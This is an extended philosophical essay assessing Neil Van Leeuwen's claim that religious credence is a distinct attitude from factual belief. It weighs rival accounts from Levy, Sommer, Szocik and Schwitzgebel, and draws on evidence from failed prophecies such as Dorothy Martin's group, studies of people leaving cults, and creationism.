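Van Leeuwen's other example comes from the anthropologist Scott Atran's 2002 book *In Gods We Trust*, which describes the Maya-speaking Itza'. The Itza' say that some people turn into animals, yet when they eat an animal they don't worry that it might be a person. Atran remarks that they ought to suspect anyone eating a pork chop of cannibalism. Van Leeuwen reasons that factual beliefs govern one another, so anyone who factually believed in these transformations would also factually believe that some animals are human, and would worry about eating them. The Itza' don't worry, so he concludes that they hold the idea as a credence.

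Difficulty can't plausibly explain this, since a man turning into a pig is much easier to picture than a God who is everywhere. But the argument also needs a premise about how likely any given chop is to have once been a person. Someone can believe that butchers occasionally sell horse as beef and still eat a hamburger without worrying. If the Itza' think that transformations are rare, or that transformed people don't end up as livestock, they have no reason to worry either.

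A better test would use an animal that people had grounds to suspect was a transformed person, such as a pig that appeared just after a reputed shape-shifter vanished. If people factually believe in such transformations, they should refuse to eat the pig, but if Van Leeuwen is right, they should be willing to eat it, at least when nothing about the situation is religious.

### Levy on ease of processing

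Levy's paper *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* extends the point about difficulty to beliefs in general. He argues that whether a belief's content is religious has nothing to do with how much the belief depends on context. Adults who studied mechanics at college still use folk physics to explain and predict motion, and people who have learnt about evolution still reason as if each species had a fixed essence. Conversely, Levy holds that theological and supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour across contexts. Religious beliefs can also support factual inference, as in the rain dance example from Konrad Talmont-Kaminski's 2016 commentary on Van Leeuwen's theory. People who dance for rain have to reason from the details of how they performed the ritual to whether it will work.

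Levy explains both patterns by processing fluency. *Make It Short and Easy*, a 2017 study of usernames and trust, defines fluency as the feeling of mental ease people have when processing information. Repetition and a clear typeface increase it, and people are more likely to judge a trivia statement true if they find it easy to process. On Levy's account, context affects whether people retrieve an idea, how easily they retrieve it and how fluently they process it. Fluency affects how intuitive the idea is, meaning how true it seems to them at that moment, and intuitive ideas guide inference and action. A doctrine could therefore be easy to use in church and hard to use elsewhere, even though the person believes it in the ordinary way throughout.

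This fits the experiment well. The students found it hard to think of God as everywhere at once, so they relied on an easier idea, and a reminder of their theology made the harder one more available.

### The physicist and the playground

Levy compares a religious person to a physicist who knows the formula for how far an object falls in a given time but doesn't use it to judge when a ball will land. Van Leeuwen replies in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation* that this comparison can't be right, because many of the religious ideas that people fail to act on are easy to understand, such as the idea that God is watching.

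He prefers to compare religion to a playground. A child pretending that red blocks are cookies will hand over a red block if someone asks for a cookie, but is more likely to offer a real cookie once the game is over. The child's response changes because the game has ended, not because the idea has become harder to process.

Van Leeuwen cites a field experiment by Duhaime (2015) with Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco. All of those who responded while the call to prayer was audible chose the most charitable option, compared with fewer than half of those who responded in the 20 minutes afterwards. Van Leeuwen finds it implausible that the idea of God became hard to process so quickly. He would be right if fluency were only about understanding, but Levy also includes retrieval, and a call to prayer can bring God to mind for a few minutes, like the other cues that Levy thinks beliefs are coupled to.

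Van Leeuwen also cites Edelman (2009), who found that people in predominantly Christian states look at less pornography than the rest of the population on Sundays but more during the week. This is a good example of an idea that is easy to understand but seems to stop guiding behavior after Sunday. However, state-level figures can't show that the people who abstain on Sundays are the same people who look at pornography during the week.

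According to Van Leeuwen, Levy's theory also makes a false prediction. If ideas that are hard to process trigger analytic thinking, religious ideas that come up outside a religious context should make people more analytic. He thinks the opposite happens, since research associates religion with intuitive thinking. The evidence for both the prediction and this association is weak. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (2014) notes that researchers have had difficulty replicating the finding that a hard-to-read font improves reasoning. *Revisiting the Relationship between Individual Differences in Analytic Thinking and Religious Belief* (2015) reports that the negative correlation between analytic thinking and religious belief depends on the order in which researchers measure them.

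Van Leeuwen concedes that abstruse theological doctrines are unintuitive. The idea of God that Barrett and Keil's students professed but did not use is the one Barrett calls "theologically correct", as opposed to the intuitive one. So Van Leeuwen has in effect accepted that Levy's explanation could work for the experiment on which his own claim about governance mainly depends. The easy ideas he turns to instead, such as that God is watching, provide evidence about when people act but little evidence about how they draw inferences.

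Van Leeuwen also objects that Levy's secular examples are not what he means by factual beliefs. The belief that a task was dull is partly evaluative. A person's view of whether they are likely to buy a ferret or a gibbon is a guess about their own future choices, and favouring one bet on a die over another is a preference. Van Leeuwen's own examples are plainer, such as the belief that ferrets are animals or that a die has six sides. These objections are fair, but they don't apply to beliefs about mechanics or evolution.

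Van Leeuwen could say that people don't always hold scientific theories as factual beliefs. When the physicist Andrei Linde heard that observations had confirmed the theory of an inflationary universe, he said that maybe he had believed it only because it was beautiful. Van Leeuwen takes this to suggest that Linde did not yet hold the theory as a factual belief. But if a belief stops counting as factual whenever it fails to guide inference, then factual beliefs guide inference by definition. Much of what people learn at school would fall outside the category, along with religious doctrine. To distinguish credence from a shaky grasp of evolution, Van Leeuwen would have to rely on the other features he attributes to credence, such as the sense of virtue that comes from acting on it.

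### Three proposed tests

Van Leeuwen proposes three ways to test his view against Levy's. He expects religions to rely widely on special places and times, such as shrines and hours of prayer, to activate people's credences. Religions clearly do this, but people would also have reason to build reminders for an ordinary belief that easily slips their mind, just as they write shopping lists and set alarms.

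Van Leeuwen also expects that people won't confuse a sacred object's physical nature with the identity their religion gives it. Catholics who receive the body of Christ, for example, don't behave as if they were about to eat human flesh. He thinks Levy's view, if anything, predicts confusion. Levy's view need not predict this, because a Catholic may have learnt that the body of Christ looks and tastes like bread, which is an ordinary belief with unusual content. Van Leeuwen answers that most Catholics don't know the distinction between substance and accident that theologians use to explain this. But they don't need the distinction to have learnt what the host will taste like.

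Van Leeuwen's last suggestion is to look for differences in the brain. Fondevila and colleagues (2015) found that the brain processes sentences about the supernatural more like metaphors than like literal language. Van Leeuwen calls this suggestive and wants far more evidence. Since supernatural sentences differ from literal ones in content, a better study would use the same sentences and compare people who factually believe them with people who hold them as credences.

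### Explanations from content

In the subtitle of his 2017 paper, Levy denied that content correlates with context sensitivity. He has since put more weight on content, notably in *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*. The two positions are compatible if the first is about a belief's topic and the second is about how much of its content a person has filled in.

He develops the idea in his reply to Sommer, who explains the apparent differences between kinds of belief by where the evidence is found. People can check the contents of their fridge, but the evidence about the economy or the truth of a religion is spread across many places, so they see different parts of it and disagree. They may also reasonably keep a belief despite an objection, assuming that it can be answered with evidence they have not seen.

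Levy thinks deference matters more than distance. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host then opens another door with no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning to two thirds. When Marilyn vos Savant explained this in a magazine, more than 10,000 people, some with doctorates in mathematics, wrote in to ridicule her. They had all the evidence but would still have done better to trust an expert. People who hold a belief on trust have good reason to resist objections they can't assess themselves.

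Levy again attributes people's failure to draw inferences to missing detail. He adds that details are often missing because people acquired the belief on trust, so deference explains the failure only indirectly. Someone may learn that all life descends from a common ancestor and little more. A student may accept that God is everywhere without considering what this means for two prayers made at the same moment, and the Itza' may never have settled how to recognise a transformed person.

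Sommer himself says that distance "cannot readily explain" why some beliefs fail to govern inference. Levy thinks it could, because the cues for inference may be missing, just like the cues for action. The experiment favours Sommer's caution, because the students had just heard about God and prayer, so the relevant cue was present.

Szocik also attributes the difference to content, but for another reason. He argues that religious people take God to be as real as anything else they believe in, but treat the belief differently because God exists outside space and time, where the senses can't reach. He adds that religious ideas sometimes govern other beliefs, as when people judge a woman to be morally good because she prays, and that this depends on the person and the strength of their faith.

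Szocik's account has trouble with both main examples. The Itza' claim is about animals that people can see and touch. The students pictured God as working through prayers in order, so the idea that God is outside time was not shaping their inferences. Szocik could say that this idea affects only how people treat evidence about God, not how they imagine him, but he would still need another explanation for the students' errors.

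The accounts do make different predictions:

| Why people don't use a doctrine | What this explanation predicts |
|---|---|
| They hold it as a credence (Van Leeuwen) | Outside a religious setting it stays idle, even when it is easy, detailed and already in mind |
| They find it hard to process (Levy in 2017) | Practice in recalling it makes them use it more, even if they learn nothing new about it |
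| They have too little detail (Levy since 2024) | Learning its consequences helps, while repeating the bare doctrine does not |
| The evidence and reminders are far away (Sommer) | They act on it more when evidence or reminders are near, and secular beliefs with equally distant evidence show the same pattern |
| It concerns something beyond the senses (Szocik) | Religious claims about visible things work like ordinary beliefs |

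An experiment could separate the first three explanations. Before hearing stories like Barrett and Keil's, one group of believers would repeat the doctrine that God is everywhere until it came to mind effortlessly, while another would work through what it implies about simultaneous prayers. Two other groups would do the same with an equally difficult piece of physics and then hear stories about moving objects. If repetition helped with both subjects, that would support the fluency explanation. If only working through the implications helped, that would support Levy's later view. To support Van Leeuwen's view, the training would have to improve people's inferences about the physics but not about God, and people would have to hear the stories in a setting he agrees is not religious.

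## Failed prophecies and departures from cults

Van Leeuwen also claims that religious credences lack evidential vulnerability, meaning that contrary evidence does not tend to extinguish them against a person's will. He contrasts them with factual belief in the Y2K problem. In 1999 many people believed that a flaw in how databases numbered dates would make computers malfunction on 1 January 2000. Hardly anything happened, and the belief disappeared. Doomsday cults also announce dates, but he says that their beliefs often survive after the date passes. He cites the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who wrote in 2001 that social psychologists were struck by how a refuted prophecy seemed to deepen commitment.

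### The flood that did not come

The classic source for that idea is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It is about Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian.

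The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. They predicted that people who had invested heavily in a belief, and who had other believers around them, would keep it after events refuted it and would try harder to convert others. According to the book, this happened. After the saucers failed to arrive at several predicted times, Martin received a "Christmas message" that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves.

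Thomas Kelly (2025), an independent scholar, disputes almost all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using UFO magazines of the period and Festinger's newly unsealed papers. He argues that the group was recruiting well before the predicted date, and that it abandoned the prophecy and fell apart soon afterwards. For example, *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of the fifty or more people who received Laughead's August letter about the flood published it, but *Roundhouse* magazine printed it in September. The book also treats similar conversations differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and it presents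 this as a sign of new zeal.

The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him that he was God's favourite son. On the night of the failure, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his own doubts. Laughead gave a long speech in reply, saying, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the Christmas message only after that.

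In 1955 Martin told the magazine *The Saucerian* that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction or the Christmas message. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads recanted. He also found no sign that they tried to spread the prophecy, although they kept writing and speaking to people who might have welcomed it.

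Some of this evidence is weaker than Kelly makes it sound. Members who went silent did not necessarily recant, and Laughead's suggestion to *The Saucerian* that "it was our spirits that were lifted" could be an attempt to rescue the prophecy. But the group did dissolve, and researchers who looked for the same effect elsewhere mostly failed to find it. Kelly cites Hardyck and Braden, who saw no surge of recruiting in a Pentecostal group in 1962, and Balch and colleagues, who found in 1983 that a failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less convinced. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that they recruited less after their predictions failed.

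Still, the Witnesses show that some religious organisations survive a failed prophecy. Reviews by J. Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999 concluded that this is common. Kelly disputes this in a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*. He says that of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two disintegrated at once, one lost many members and one can't be traced. He adds that groups that collapse are harder to find and study, so the literature overstates how many survive.

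Even a good count of surviving groups would be weak evidence about members' attitudes, because a group can survive by losing the members who believed the prediction and keeping those who never took it very seriously. *When Prophecy Fails* reports that only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, where the Laugheads lived, were heavily committed.

Van Leeuwen could reply that some of the group's beliefs did persist. The group held to the Christmas message for some days, and Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from aliens for years. He says only that a cult's "cluster" of beliefs often survives, and a belief in alien contact was certainly part of the cluster. But then he has to treat Y2K the same way. People who stopped expecting computers to fail on 1 January 2000 still believed that software can mishandle dates. In both cases, people gave up the forecast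 but kept the outlook behind it. Believers in Y2K could also explain the quiet night much as Martin explained the missing flood, by saying that people had averted the disaster in time. The difference is that anyone could check whether programmers had repaired the software. So the comparison no longer shows that religious forecasts resist refutation and ordinary ones don't. At most it shows that religious forecasts often come from an outlook that is hard to check, which someone with the one-attitude view can accept.

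### Why people leave

Van Leeuwen's other main evidence comes from the French sociologist Romy Sauvayre, who in 2011 described the stages of leaving a cult. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values triggered the last stage of doubt before the person left. A member might conclude, for instance, that the guru had behaved immorally. Van Leeuwen infers that these people had learned nothing that bore on whether the doctrines were true, and adds that they could tolerate a guru's factual mistakes. His paper doesn't give the number of cases or say how Sauvayre collected them, so readers cannot judge from it how precise the percentage is.

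The inference depends on whether a guru's immorality is evidence against what he taught, and it often is. Many gurus teach that they are enlightened or that their practices make people good, and a guru who abuses his followers is a counterexample to both claims. His conduct can also undermine doctrines that aren't about him. Followers usually have only his word for these doctrines, and someone who has deceived people about money may well have deceived them about the afterlife. Similarly, an investor who learns that her adviser has defrauded another client will stop believing what he told her about her own account, which is an ordinary response to evidence even though the fraud also conflicts with her values.

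Van Leeuwen's inference requires cases in which followers stop believing a doctrine unrelated to the guru's character because he was, for example, cruel, even though they still think he is honest and well informed. The 71% figure doesn't separate these cases from the others.

Another problem is that the figure concerns only the last stage of doubt. Someone may notice false predictions and contradictions for years and then leave over an affair, in which case the affair prompted the departure but the evidence was much of the reason for it. Leaving a group is also different from ceasing to believe what it teaches. People can leave in disgust while still accepting the doctrine, or stay for their friends after they stop believing it.

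Former members may also not be able to explain their own departures accurately. Van Eck Duymaer van Twist (2017), who has studied minority religions for nearly two decades, writes in *How beliefs may come and go* that hindsight "builds a new frame" for them, in which they may draw on stories of victimhood or undue influence. If so, a person who left because the doctrines stopped making sense might later remember mainly how badly the leader behaved. People who prefer to think that they reasoned their way out could have the opposite bias.

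Sauvayre's approach does not obviously favour a separate attitude either. According to BulleS's notice of her later book on the subject, *Croire à l'incroyable* (2012), she wanted to explain how someone can *rationally* come to hold implausible beliefs. That question makes most sense if the beliefs respond to reasons, even if they are poor or one-sided reasons.

Van Leeuwen also cites as evidence a proposal by Pennycook and colleagues (2012) about why analytic thinkers tend to be less religious. People who are less inclined to notice conflicts in information, such as one between a statistic and a stereotype, are more likely to profess religious views. He takes this to mean that people hold credences in a frame of mind where evidence isn't what matters. But the task with statistics and stereotypes has nothing to do with religion, and someone who overlooks conflicts there will presumably overlook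 them in many areas, including matters of plain fact. This would explain a generally weaker response to evidence, whereas his theory requires the same person to respond to evidence about the garage and not to evidence about God.

### Pastors, consultants and Brother Henry

If evidence doesn't remove credences, something else must, and Van Leeuwen proposes special authority. He also uses special authority to separate religious credence from other ideology. He doesn't require a religion to have gods, so without this criterion he couldn't exclude, for example, some forms of nationalism.

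Van Leeuwen's test is to ask what discredits an authority. A pastor might lose his job over an affair, for example, while a computer consultant would not. He grants that prestige also influences factual beliefs, but thinks that credence and factual belief each have their own conditions for prestige, so a person can have one kind of prestige without the other.

The pastor example mostly concerns what people hire a pastor to do, though looking for what discredits an authority is sensible. Setting a moral example is part of a pastor's job but not a consultant's. A congregation that dismisses its pastor also normally goes on believing what he preached. Van Leeuwen defines vulnerability to special authority in terms of what happens to credences, so dismissals are relevant only if the congregation's doctrines change too. Sauvayre's cult leavers are closer to what he needs, since on his reading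 they rejected the guru's doctrines as well as the guru.

He finds indirect support in a remark by Harris and Koenig that young children don't always give God or the Tooth Fairy quite the same status as scientific entities. He admits that other interpretations are possible. For example, children may be responding to differences in adults' testimony about germs and the Tooth Fairy, rather than to a difference in the kind of authority.

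Kelly's archival material is better evidence than either, though he didn't collect it for this purpose. At one meeting in November, the whole group sat meditating until Riecken arrived, and Martin at once asked if he had a message. In December she told him that no one was to contradict him. Riecken wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had had anything to tell it. This deference didn't rest on a record of being right. When the prophecy failed, Martin recovered once Riecken, known to the group as Brother Henry, said that he believed again, though he had brought her no new information about saucers or floods. This is very much the influence Van Leeuwen would expect an anointed figure to have.

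Other incidents fit his theory less well. The group thought that Riecken belonged to a brotherhood of higher beings, so they may have trusted him because they considered him well informed. Elizabeth Williams, an observer, told the group she had dreamed of a luminous man saving her from a flood. She had invented the dream, but Martin seems to have taken her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. When Williams pretended to channel messages for one woman in the group, the woman doubted her powers, and Williams regretted not having gathered more inside information to convince her. Both Martin and this woman were looking for evidence, even if they were bad at judging it.

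After the prophecy failed, some members gave Martin money for her living expenses, but one observer noted that this was "not a contribution to the cause of the sect". They still cared about her but had apparently stopped supporting what she taught. If their attitude toward her teaching had depended on her character and standing rather than on whether she was right, it should have lasted longer. The case isn't decisive, because sympathy for someone in trouble is not reverence, and the failure may have undermined Martin's anointed role as well as her reputation for accuracy.

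### Ancestors who did not return

Van Leeuwen himself discusses a group whose members seem to have abandoned their beliefs because of evidence. In 1995, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse described a splinter group of the Pomio Kivung, a religious movement in Papua New Guinea. Its members held frequent, elaborate rituals that they thought would bring their ancestors back. When the ancestors didn't come, the group disbanded and its members returned to the mainstream religion.

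He replies that hunger and other practical pressures were also pushing the group to disband. This is plausible, since McCauley and Lawson have argued that rituals are rarely both frequent and spectacular, and one likely reason is that such rituals use too many resources. He then argues that, even if evidence did play a part, the case helps to explain why religious attitudes usually lack evidential vulnerability. Attitudes that have it tend to die out, as this one did, so those that remain are mostly ones that evidence can't undermine.

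This makes the theory hard to refute if a group's survival is the only test, because either outcome fits. Under the theory, members of a group that outlives its failed prophecy had credences, while members of a group that disbands had a rarer attitude outside the usual cluster.

The theory can avoid this problem because the marks of factual belief, on Van Leeuwen's account, tend to occur together. People who will give up a prophecy when it fails should therefore be acting on it in every part of their lives and drawing inferences from it before the date arrives, and an observer could record whether they are. Martin's followers fit this prediction reasonably well. Laughead lost his job for promoting her teachings, members removed all the metal from their clothes to prepare for the saucers, and belief in the flood did not last long. This is roughly how factual belief should behave, so the group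 that became the standard example of faith surviving refutation looks more like people who factually believed a religious prophecy and were wrong. The theory is compatible with such people, but they can't also be evidence for credence.

An alternative to his explanation from selection is that doctrines may survive when their content is hard to check, whatever attitude people take to them. For example, it is much easier to check whether the ancestors return after a ritual than whether they watch over us. If this explanation is right, ordinary beliefs would produce the same pattern. Testing the two explanations would require comparing doctrines that are equally easy to check, to see whether some survive repeated failure because of how people hold them.

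The rain dance in Talmont-Kaminski's commentary suggests that even an easily checked ritual leaves room for excuses. If dancers infer from the details of their performance whether it will work, they can also blame a missed step when it stays dry. Such excuses are compatible with ordinary factual belief, since a cook whose bread fails to rise also blames the yeast before giving up on baking. Dancers who never changed anything after a failure and felt no need for an excuse would count against ordinary belief.

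### When a lack of evidence is a fault

Van Leeuwen also makes a claim about how people ought to think. Under his Principle of Balance, an attitude's influence should match its openness to evidence, and he calls an attitude with wide influence and no such openness "perverse". His corresponding Principle of Immunity excuses attitudes that keep to their appropriate setting and don't govern other attitudes.

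The setting in which a credence is active is small for people who practise Christianity only once a week, but for others it may grow to cover questions of science or history. If the credence remains closed to evidence as its setting grows, the person moves towards extremist credence. Van Leeuwen adds that such an attitude would not be vicious merely because its content was false and unsupported by evidence.

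He concedes that "balanced" and "appropriate" still need analysis, though much depends on them. A believer who refuses medicine for a sick child may regard illness as the right setting for faith. Martin's group also fares surprisingly well under the balance principle. Their belief in the flood cost Laughead his job and helped to bring his family before a court, but if it was as vulnerable to evidence as Kelly's account suggests, it was in balance. The problem was that they had such poor grounds for the belief in the first place, which neither principle addresses.

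Some philosophers object to the theory on the basis of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which discusses certainties such as "there is an external world" that people don't infer from evidence or seriously test. Philosophers call these certainties hinges because the rest of a person's thinking depends on them. The objectors argue that credences resist evidence because they are hinges, not because they are religious. "God exists" can be a hinge for a believer, just as "only matter exists" can be one for an atheist. Many religious beliefs, such as those about the lives of the apostles, are open to revision because less depends on them.

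On this view, religious hinges also lack the other features that Van Leeuwen attributes to credence. People absorb many of them in childhood without choosing them. If someone holds as a hinge that the Qur'an is the word of God, her other beliefs have to fit around it, so it governs them. It also guides her whenever it is relevant, not just during worship. A more specific idea, such as that the Eucharist is the body of Christ, may seem to guide people only in some situations, but so does a person's belief about their own name, which guides them only when someone asks for it or calls it out.

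A hinge therefore has wide influence and little or no vulnerability to evidence. Van Leeuwen calls this combination extremist and doubts that anyone fully has it. Taken literally, Balance would make it perverse to be certain that there is an external world. He could classify that certainty as an intuitive belief, shaped by natural selection rather than evidence, but that category won't cover "God exists" or "only matter exists". He would have to show that most believers' central commitments have no influence outside religious settings, and the Vezo interviews and the experiment on stories about God don't establish that.

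The hinge view fits the case of Martin's circle quite well. She and the Laugheads could drop the date of the flood because it was a detail, but they kept the idea of contact with aliens, which was central. The hinge view has more trouble with Sauvayre's finding. If a guru's teachings are the hinges of a follower's life, it is not obvious why discovering his immorality should dislodge them when his factual mistakes did not. Van Leeuwen can at least explain this by special authority. A defender of the hinge view could reply that the hinge was the guru's goodness rather than his predictions, which would also explain why so many followers put up with his mistakes for so long.

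## Prayer beside medicine and a young Earth beside geology

Many religious people admit to doubts and make backup plans, whereas Wittgenstein's certainties rule out serious doubt. Van Leeuwen's book describes a member of the Vineyard, an evangelical Christian movement, who got an electric shock from a coffee maker. This person called the shock a demonic attack in religious settings but described it in mundane terms elsewhere, and also repaired the machine. Van Leeuwen also notes that people who pray for healing go to the doctor, and takes these cases as evidence that people often don't factually believe what they profess about demons and prayer.

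Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Religious Believers Normally Do and Should Want Their Religious Credences to Align*, thinks that weak belief, meaning ordinary factual belief held with less than full confidence, could explain much of this evidence. Going to the doctor shows that a person isn't 100% sure that prayer will work, but even someone who is 75% sure has good reason to go.

### What a visit to the doctor reveals

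Suppose a woman with an infection is 75% confident that God heals people who pray. If she is right, prayer will certainly cure her. If she is wrong, prayer does nothing, and her chance of recovery is 20% without treatment and 90% with it. With these made-up figures, her overall chances are:

- Prayer alone: 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 20% = 80%
- Prayer and a doctor: 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 90% = 97.5%

So seeing the doctor raises her chance of recovery by 17.5 percentage points. If recovery is worth $10,000 to her, the visit is worth $1,750, and she should go if it costs $200. More generally, if her confidence that prayer heals is *p*, the visit is worth $7,000 × (1 − *p*). At $200, she should go unless *p* is above about 97%.

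Another woman holds the doctrine only as a credence and factually believes that prayer has no medical effect. For her the visit is worth the full $7,000, so she should go as well. Since both women pray and see the doctor, doing both is not evidence for either attitude. But if the price rises to $4,000, the weak believer should stay at home and pray, while the woman with the credence should still go.

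A single price only measures confidence, though. Someone with an ordinary belief held at 30% would pay up to $4,900, so she would go too. To show a difference in kind, a researcher would have to test what changes the price a person will pay. If her belief is ordinary, she should name the same price at church and at work unless she learns something in between, and her confidence should fall when she meets good evidence against the belief. Suppose she is 75% confident that prayer heals, then reads about a trial in which prayer had no effect, a result she thinks is four times as likely if prayer doesn't heal as if it does. Her odds should fall from 3 to 1 in favour of prayer to 3 to 4, or about 43% confidence, and she should then be willing to pay $4,000 for the doctor.

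| Behaviour | Ordinary belief at 75% | Credence, with a factual belief that prayer has no medical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $200 for a doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Admits to doubts | Likely | Possible |
| Pays $4,000 for a doctor | No | Yes |
| Most she will pay, at church and at work | $1,750 in both places | $7,000 at work, perhaps less at church |
| Most she will pay after reading about the trial | $4,000 | $7,000, as before |
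| What she professes after reading about the trial | The doctrine, with less confidence | The doctrine, as firmly as before |

The trial is the cleaner comparison because Levy could attribute a difference between church and work to reminders. Even so, a believer who thinks that God doesn't act on request in researchers' tests has little reason to change her mind.

We learn as little from a person repairing the coffee maker as from a person seeing the doctor. A repair is cheap, and a demon could presumably attack someone by damaging a wire, so even a person who was certain about the demon would want to fix the machine. We would learn more from how the person felt about the machine afterwards. Someone who is 75% confident that a demon caused the shock should stay wary of it, since a new wire doesn't get rid of a demon, while someone with only a credence should make coffee without worrying.

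Weak belief doesn't by itself explain why the person described the shock differently in different settings, because someone who is 75% confident in one setting should be equally confident in another. But people adjust what they say to their listeners, and most wouldn't mention demons to an electrician.

### Sixty per cent confidence in hell

Schwitzgebel agrees that weak belief can't be the full explanation. Van Leeuwen, citing Dennett, points out that people who profess that God condemns masturbators to hell may masturbate anyway. Even 60% confidence in eternal damnation ought to stop almost anyone. If hell were only a million times as bad as the act is pleasant, the act would still be a bad bet for anyone whose confidence was above one in a million. Confidence lower than that wouldn't count as even a weak belief.

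This is probably the best answer to the weak-belief objection, but it shows only that low confidence wouldn't make the behaviour rational. Smokers have an ordinary belief that cigarettes cause cancer and still smoke, and Van Leeuwen doesn't require people with factual beliefs to be fully rational. Schwitzgebel suggests that believers might feel nervous and guilty, and hope that God will later forgive them for taking the risk. If so, the attitude affects them well beyond Sunday, which a credence shouldn't do.

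In *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics*, a reply to two critics, Van Leeuwen argues that when critics say belief varies in strength, they concede something to a theory like his own. It is hard to see why this would be a concession, since a person can be 55% or 99% sure that the supermarket closes at nine and have the same attitude in both cases.

### Pressure to reconcile

A person can believe that it is raining and imagine sunshine without having to reconcile them. Believers who notice a conflict between Genesis and geology usually seem less relaxed about it. *The Overlapping Dispositional Profiles of Different Types of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2022) reports that the philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who re-examined Dorothy Martin's group) raised this objection to Van Leeuwen at a workshop in Princeton. Anyone who treats credence and belief as separate attitudes also has to explain why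 it would be odd, at the least, for someone to say that they have a religious credence that Jesus rose from the dead but don't believe that he did.

Van Leeuwen (2022), in *The Rational Pressure Argument*, a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, calls this the most interesting objection to his view. He illustrates it with the Mormon doctrine that American Indians descend from the Lamanites, an offshoot of the Israelites. As the church came to recognise the evidence for migration from Asia, it began to call the Lamanites the "principal ancestors" of American Indians, and in 2006 it put them merely "among" the ancestors. Van Leeuwen infers that the people who shape church doctrine felt some rational pressure to fit it to what they knew. Then he imagines Jim, a Mormon historian, and sets out the argument roughly as follows:

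1. Jim has some cognitive attitude to the stories and doctrines of his church.
2. He has factual beliefs that bear on whether they are true.
3. He feels pressure to make the two cohere, at least by removing obvious contradictions.
4. People feel no such pressure between their factual beliefs and other attitudes, such as imagining or desire.
5. So Jim's attitude to the doctrines is factual belief.

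Van Leeuwen doubts that step 3 holds for most people, because ethnographic research suggests that Westerners like Jim are unusual in feeling this pressure. But his main reply is that step 4 is false. A guess is not a belief, because people guess at will and don't use their guesses as background for other reasoning. Yet someone who guesses that a jar contains 10,002 jelly beans, and then learns that it contains fewer than 8,000, will feel that the guess has to change. He makes much the same argument about hypotheses and about accepting something in a context.

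Acceptance is the weakest of these examples, because an engineer can treat a beam as perfectly rigid while knowing that no beam is. But the point about guessing is correct and is enough to refute the argument as stated.

Schwitzgebel replies that guesses and hypotheses use the same map as beliefs. Someone who believes that a jar holds 4,000 to 8,000 beans and guesses 7,000 marks a point on that map. Someone who hypothesises that a certain gene causes a disease fills in a vague part of it. Neither has a separate map that could conflict with the first, as people do for what they imagine or desire. So if religious attitudes come under the same pressure as guesses, they seem to belong on the map of how the world is, and the purpose of the second map becomes unclear.

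The comparison with guessing has another problem. People revise a guess to fit what they know about the jar, never the reverse. The Mormon church also changed the doctrine to fit the evidence, but creationists who say that the Earth is young and mainstream science is wrong have kept the doctrine and rejected the geology. Schwitzgebel expects most American Christians who notice the conflict to either reject the geology or reread the creation stories as myth or metaphor. He allows that some people happily hold both that the Earth is literally young and that it is old, but thinks most don't.

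Van Leeuwen's theory can accommodate young-Earth creationists if their denial of geology is itself a credence. He suspects that many ideological distortions of fact are credences, such as the claim that global warming doesn't exist, and he cites young-Earth creationism as an example of an attitude that lacks evidential vulnerability. Creationists would then hold "the geologists are wrong" as a credence, as they do Genesis, and their factual beliefs about rocks would be unaffected. But if every sign of conflict with geology can be classed as another credence, nothing creationists say could count as evidence that their religious beliefs are factual beliefs. The theory's prediction therefore has to rest on how creationists act when the age of a rock matters to them.

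Van Leeuwen could also explain the pressure by a lack of self-knowledge. In *Beyond Fakers and Fanatics* he claims that people typically don't realise that their credences differ from factual beliefs. Someone who mistakes a credence for a factual belief will naturally try to reconcile it with geology, even if nothing requires this. He doesn't use this explanation in the guest post, but researchers could test it. If it is right, the pressure should fade in people who come to see their faith as a different kind of attitude from factual belief.

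Van Leeuwen thinks that factual beliefs are under pressure to agree with one another, which he takes to be universal, and that the pressure on credences is much weaker. In the guest post, he wonders why some cultures feel this weaker pressure more than others, and he leaves open whether people *ought* to reconcile their credences with their factual beliefs. De Cruz (2024), in *Reasonable compartmentalization?*, takes up a version of the second question, asking whether believers who keep their doctrines apart from practical life are being reasonable. Van Leeuwen answers her, as he does Levy, with the idea of p-irrationality.

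### A creationist on events 65 million years ago

Creationism is hard to test through behaviour because the age of the Earth makes almost no difference to what most people do. An exception is Marcus Ross, a creationist who wrote a dissertation about events 65 million years ago. He must have reasoned at length from dates that a young Earth rules out, which at first sight is what someone with two maps would do.

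But the dissertation doesn't show which of the two Ross took to be true. He may have factually believed the old dates and held the young Earth as a credence, as Van Leeuwen's prediction requires. Or he may have factually believed that the Earth is young and accepted the old dates, in Bratman's sense, only for his work. In that case his acceptance of the old dates is the attitude limited to one setting, much as a historian can calculate where Ptolemy's astronomy puts Mars without believing that the planets circle the Earth. This second reading is compatible with Schwitzgebel's one-map view, because people can assume something for a particular purpose without changing what they believe. Ross may also have been unsure which was true.

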